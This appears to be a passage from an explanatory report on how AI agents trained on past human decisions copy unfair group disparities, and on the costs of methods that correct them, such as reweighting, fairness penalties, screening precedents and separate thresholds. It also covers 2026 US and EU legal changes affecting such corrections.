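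Researchers can calculate the measure in very few real cases. St George's is the standard example of a faithful copy, but the published accounts don't give the panel's gap and the program's gap on the same forms. In Li, Raymond and Bergman's recruiting data, the supervised model picked fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic interviewees as the recruiters had. The recruiters' gap is the wrong baseline for measuring amplification, though, because the model had not learned from their choices. Picking a fixed number of top scorers may well have contributed to the drop, as in the example of the retailer with a fixed budget.

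Tenev's mortgage experiment fits the definition best because it used real applications and a bias he added himself. The gap was 13.1 points in the altered decisions and 10.9 in the model's, so the amplification was −2.2 points. Tenev matched the model's overall number of denials to that in the altered decisions, which would widen the gap if the model could identify the disfavored group. This model's proxies for that group were too weak to offset the denials it gave to the wrong people.

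## What reduces a copied disparity, and what does it cost?

Suppose the retailer has concluded from a name swap that its clerks' 25-point gap is unequal treatment. It can then repair the log, train the agent to predict something else, change the training itself, control which precedents it gives the agent, or adjust the agent after training.

### Repairing the records

The clerks' decisions on group B look as if they refused 36 of every 100 claims without considering them and treated the other 64 fairly. The log doesn't show which refusals were made this way, and situation testing finds only suspicious patterns around a case. If the retailer knew which 36 claims these were, it could drop them from the log, which would leave 45 approvals among 64 claims, or 70 percent. Or it could keep them and relabel the 25 that deserved approval.

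Reweighting doesn't require anyone to identify the unfair decisions. If each approval of a group B claim counts 2.85 times as much in training as each refusal, the agent learns an approval rate of 70 percent for the group. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derive such weights from an assumption about how the bias arose. They suppose that a fair set of decisions exists, that it meets some chosen standard such as equal approval rates, and that the staff stayed as close to it as their bias allowed. In the simplest case, the fair odds of approval for a group are then the recorded odds times a constant:

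$$\frac{p_{\text{fair}}}{1-p_{\text{fair}}} = e^{\lambda}\,\frac{p_{\text{recorded}}}{1-p_{\text{recorded}}}$$

Their algorithm finds $\lambda$ by trial and error.

1. Train a model on the log with equal weights.
2. Compare its approval rate for each protected group with the overall rate.
3. Where a group's rate is too low, raise that group's $\lambda$, so that its approvals count for more and its refusals for less.
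4. Retrain with the new weights and repeat.

If the retailer lists only group B as protected, the algorithm raises B's approval rate to A's 70 percent. If it lists both groups and they are the same size, the algorithm lowers A's rate and raises B's until both are 58 percent. Both options close the gap, but the second takes 12 points from group A, even though nobody had claimed that A gained them unfairly.

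Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where the right answers are known. They relabeled a random 20 percent of the training images as the digit 2. A model trained on the altered labels classified 88.2 percent of new digits correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2 percent, compared with 97.9 percent for a model trained on the correct labels. The researchers helped the algorithm by giving it the true share of 2s.

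On ordinary datasets, the same correction appears to reduce accuracy more. The table shows the remaining gap between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, in percentage points, and the share of predictions that differed from the recorded labels. It also includes two methods applied at later stages of building an agent.

| Method | Income: gap | Income: errors | German credit: gap | German credit: errors | Crime by community: gap | Crime by community: errors |
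|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 | 14.2% | 7.7 | 24.9% | 42.1 | 11.6% |
| Reweighted records | 0.4 | 16.5% | 1.4 | 25.2% | 1.1 | 30.1% |
| Fairness penalty in training | 2.0 | 20.5% | 4.1 | 25.5% | 5.2 | 28.5% |
| Scores adjusted after training | 1.3 | 16.6% | 3.5 | 24.9% | 6.5 | 32.1% |

The German percentages are consistent with a test set of 330 people, so reweighting added one error there. In the crime data, it more than doubled the errors. If the labels record unfair decisions, some of these "errors" are corrections. If they record facts, such as measured crime rates, the errors are real and the assumption that fair labels would have equal rates was wrong. The algorithm cannot determine which case applies.

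Jiang and Nachum prefer reweighting to relabeling partly for legal reasons. They cite an argument by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst that changing the labels might count as training on falsified data.

Another way to repair the records is to hide clues to a person's group. Masking names and other words that hint at the group nearly removed the bias in Peña and colleagues' résumé screener. Hiding clues works less well when they are also legitimately relevant to the decision or when nobody knows what they are.

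### Changing what the agent learns to predict

An agent that learns from later outcomes doesn't copy refusals directly, but it may not treat groups more equally. In Li, Raymond and Bergman's recruiting data, the model trained on interview results picked fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. Adding an exploration bonus reversed that drop but somewhat lowered the estimated hiring rate.

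It is easier to have the agent follow the written policy. If the toy shop's rule is to pay anyone who has a receipt, an agent can apply the rule without seeing any past decisions, so it can't learn the clerks' habits from them. However, policies give little guidance on close calls, where unequal treatment tends to occur, and a language model that has to decide those cases may bring its own biases. A policy can also be the source of the disparity. Earnest had a rule that automatically refused non-citizens without a green card, and an agent that followed it would have refused the same people.

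### Adding fairness to the training objective

A developer who keeps the old decisions as the target can add a term to the cloning objective that penalizes the gap between groups. In the refund example, approving everyone at the overall rate instead of copying the clerks raised the loss by 0.032, so equal rates score better than the copy only if the penalty on a 25-point gap is more than 0.032.

Whether the correction works can depend on which gap it penalizes. Suppose each group submits 100 claims, of which 60 deserve payment. The clerks pay all 60 in group A but only 40 in group B, so 20 of their 60 refusals in B are mistakes. An ideal agent would pay every deserving claim. Measured against the clerks' decisions, it would show no gap between the groups on approved claims, because it pays them all, but it would show a gap on refused claims, because it pays a third of B's and none of A's.

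A constraint called equal opportunity applies only to cases recorded as approvals, so the ideal agent satisfies it. Equalized odds also requires the agent to approve recorded refusals at the same rate in each group, which the ideal agent doesn't do. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Recovering from Biased Data*. When staff wrongly refuse deserving members of one group at random, equal opportunity and reweighting each recover the best classifier under certain conditions, but equalized odds doesn't. They find that requiring equal approval rates is also inadequate, although it would do no harm in this example because both groups deserve the same number of payments.

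Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, avoid choosing a single measure. They train a model to do better than the human decisions on accuracy and several fairness measures at once. Let $f_k$ be the model's score on measure $k$ and $\tilde f_k$ the score of one set of human decisions, with lower scores better. The model's penalty is

$$\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k-\tilde f_k)+1\bigr)$$

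The penalty for a measure disappears only once the model beats the human decisions on that measure by at least $1/\alpha_k$. If $\alpha_k$ is 50, this margin is 2 points. If the clerks have a 25-point gap, an agent with a 24-point gap would still incur half a unit of penalty, while an agent with a 23-point gap would incur none. Training also adjusts the margins.

The model beat between 96 and 100 percent of the reference decisions on all four measures at once, using data about incomes and reoffending. The 96 percent can't be exact, because another table in the paper gives 94 percent for one measure alone. No other method did as well on the income data. On the reoffending data without added noise, two older methods that adjust a model after training also beat every reference decision, so the advantage there is slight.

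Memarrast and colleagues generated these reference decisions with existing fairness algorithms instead of collecting them from people, in some tests after flipping a fifth of the labels and group memberships. The method also requires the right answers to measure accuracy, and a log of decisions doesn't provide them. Its standard is low too, because if all the clerks are prejudiced, an agent can beat every one of them and still treat group B badly. The researchers acknowledge this limit by assuming that the people being imitated mean well. A successor, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), applies the same idea to control and robotics tasks and reports that it handles poor demonstrations better than existing approaches, but doesn't test fairness.

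### Screening precedents

If an agent looks up past decisions, the retailer can change what it retrieves. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, removing the decisions from wrongly denied precedents raised DeepSeek's approval rate on close calls by 27.5 points, and removing the past cases themselves raised it by another 22. So retrieving the rule instead of the exceptions removes the effect of unfair precedents entirely. But it also loses the consistency that precedents were meant to provide, and the model's answers to the same request varied between tries.

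A milder option is to stop the search from matching on postcode or writing style. If both groups' cases drew on the same pool of precedents, group A's approval rate on close calls would fall by about 5 points and group B's would rise by about 5, closing the 10-point gap estimated earlier. This assumes that group membership no longer affects which precedents the search finds, which is hard to guarantee when it compares free text.

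Reviewers could also remove precedents that contradict the policy, but finding a habit of making exceptions for one group requires comparing the groups' exceptions across the whole database.

### Correcting a finished agent

The easiest correction to try is an instruction in the prompt. Such instructions had mixed results in the tests described earlier on lending and on grading support staff, and Cook and Kazinnik's edits to models' internal activity closed only part of the lending gaps. These tests all concern biases the models had before they were given any company's log, so they are weak evidence that an instruction or an edit would undo a bias that fine-tuning had reinforced thousands of times.

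Separate thresholds are more predictable. In the earlier example with strong, borderline and weak claims, the agent refused all of group B's borderline claims because staff had approved only 40 percent of them. If group B's cutoff were lowered from 50 to 35 percent, the agent would pay those claims, as it already does for group A, and each group's overall approval rate would be 67 percent. But the agent must know each customer's group when it decides, and setting a lower cutoff for one group is one of the most open ways to treat groups differently.

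Human review adds little if the reviewers see the agent's recommendation first, since people tend to follow it. Staff can instead decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation, which takes more time but gives the retailer independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

### Does correction throw away expertise?

Old decisions can contain knowledge that no policy captures, and a crude correction can remove it along with the bias. It can also create unequal treatment where there was none. At the toy shop, clerks treated both groups alike, and the 20-point gap arose because fewer customers in group B had receipts. If the shop reweighted its log until the groups had equal approval rates, with A's rate unchanged, its agent would approve 69 percent of group B's claims without a receipt, compared with 40 percent of group A's.

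The shop can avoid this by correcting only the difference between claims with the same paperwork. This narrower correction has different effects on the three shops described earlier.

| Shop | Difference between claims with the same paperwork | Overall gap before | Overall gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | 5 points against group B | 20 points | 15 points |
| Toy shop | None | 20 points | 20 points |
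| Bookshop | 5 points in favor of group B | 20 points | 25 points |

At the bookshop, treating people equally widens the disparity. A company that adopts this method has to be ready to defend the remaining gap and to argue that it is fair to ask for receipts.

The reply to the manager depends on how complete the log is. If the software has no field for receipts, the effect of clerks' knowledge of them ends up in the unexplained part of the disparity, and the correction removes it. The 2-point gap in mortgage denials that Bhutta and colleagues could not explain may likewise reflect information missing from the data. The best remedy is to record the missing fact. If that isn't possible, the company can use a name swap to measure how much staff react to the name itself, and limit its correction to that amount.

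The staff's supposed expertise also needs evidence. Li, Raymond and Bergman found little sign of it in the recruiters they studied, and the British loan examiners turned away profitable customers. A company can test its staff's hunches by approving a random sample of the cases they would refuse. It will pay some bad claims, but it will learn which hunches are worth keeping.

### The legal bind in the United States

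Measuring a gap, calculating weights and setting separate thresholds all require data on who belongs to which group. Without that data, a company can't detect the disparity, but the agent still learns it through proxies for group membership. If the company collects the data and uses it to change decisions, it may face a complaint that it is treating people differently because of race or sex.

One compromise is to use group membership during training but hide it from the finished agent. When Jiang and Nachum tested this on income data, hiding group membership left a gap of 3.3 points instead of 0.4 and raised the error rate from 16.5 to 17.4 percent. On data about reoffending, it raised the error rate from 35 to 43 percent, and on the other three datasets it made little difference. Jiang and Nachum consider reweighting more in line with legal standards than changing labels, but the weights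 still depend on group membership, and it is unclear how a court would treat them.

The federal government has recently turned against disparate impact, the doctrine that gave companies the strongest reason to look for such gaps. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the change, traces it to an April 2025 executive order. The order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

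In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on April 22, 2026 that removes the "effects test" from its regulation and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule also bars lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programs, which direct credit to underserved groups. These programs had been one of the few openly group-conscious remedies available to lenders. A further rule in May dropped prices and denial reasons from the data lenders must report on small business loans, which will make outside audits harder.

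The April rule took effect on July 21 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026), but it may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Theirs was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

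The Justice Department has issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says the opinion doesn't change Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, or end private or state claims. So suits like the one against Workday can continue. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools for unintentional bias.

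The EEOC has moved in the same direction. On June 30 it rescinded two guidance documents nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The documents covered voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. In July the commission voted to propose ending large employers' yearly reports on the race and sex of their workers. Its chair argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, as Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. Employers could still collect the data for themselves.

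American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*, however, lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. In Massachusetts, Earnest must test its models for unfair lending every year. A national lender may therefore have to look for disparities under state law and face federal suspicion if it uses race to close them.

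Federal law still prohibits deliberate unequal treatment, so it is illegal to copy clerks who refused people because of their race. The legally safest corrections are applying the written policy, recording the missing receipt, and removing a precedent that broke the rules, because none of them uses a person's group to make the decision. These corrections can shrink a copied disparity, but measuring the reduction requires group data.

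### The EU's rules on training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act's list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not ordinary refunds.

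These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025; timeline updated October 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment left the data-governance obligations for Annex III systems unchanged. The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so developers still lack most of the official detail on how to comply.

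The Act as published in 2024 also lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough, subject to safeguards. Whether a particular correction, such as a lower cutoff for one group, is lawful still depends on Europe's separate discrimination laws.
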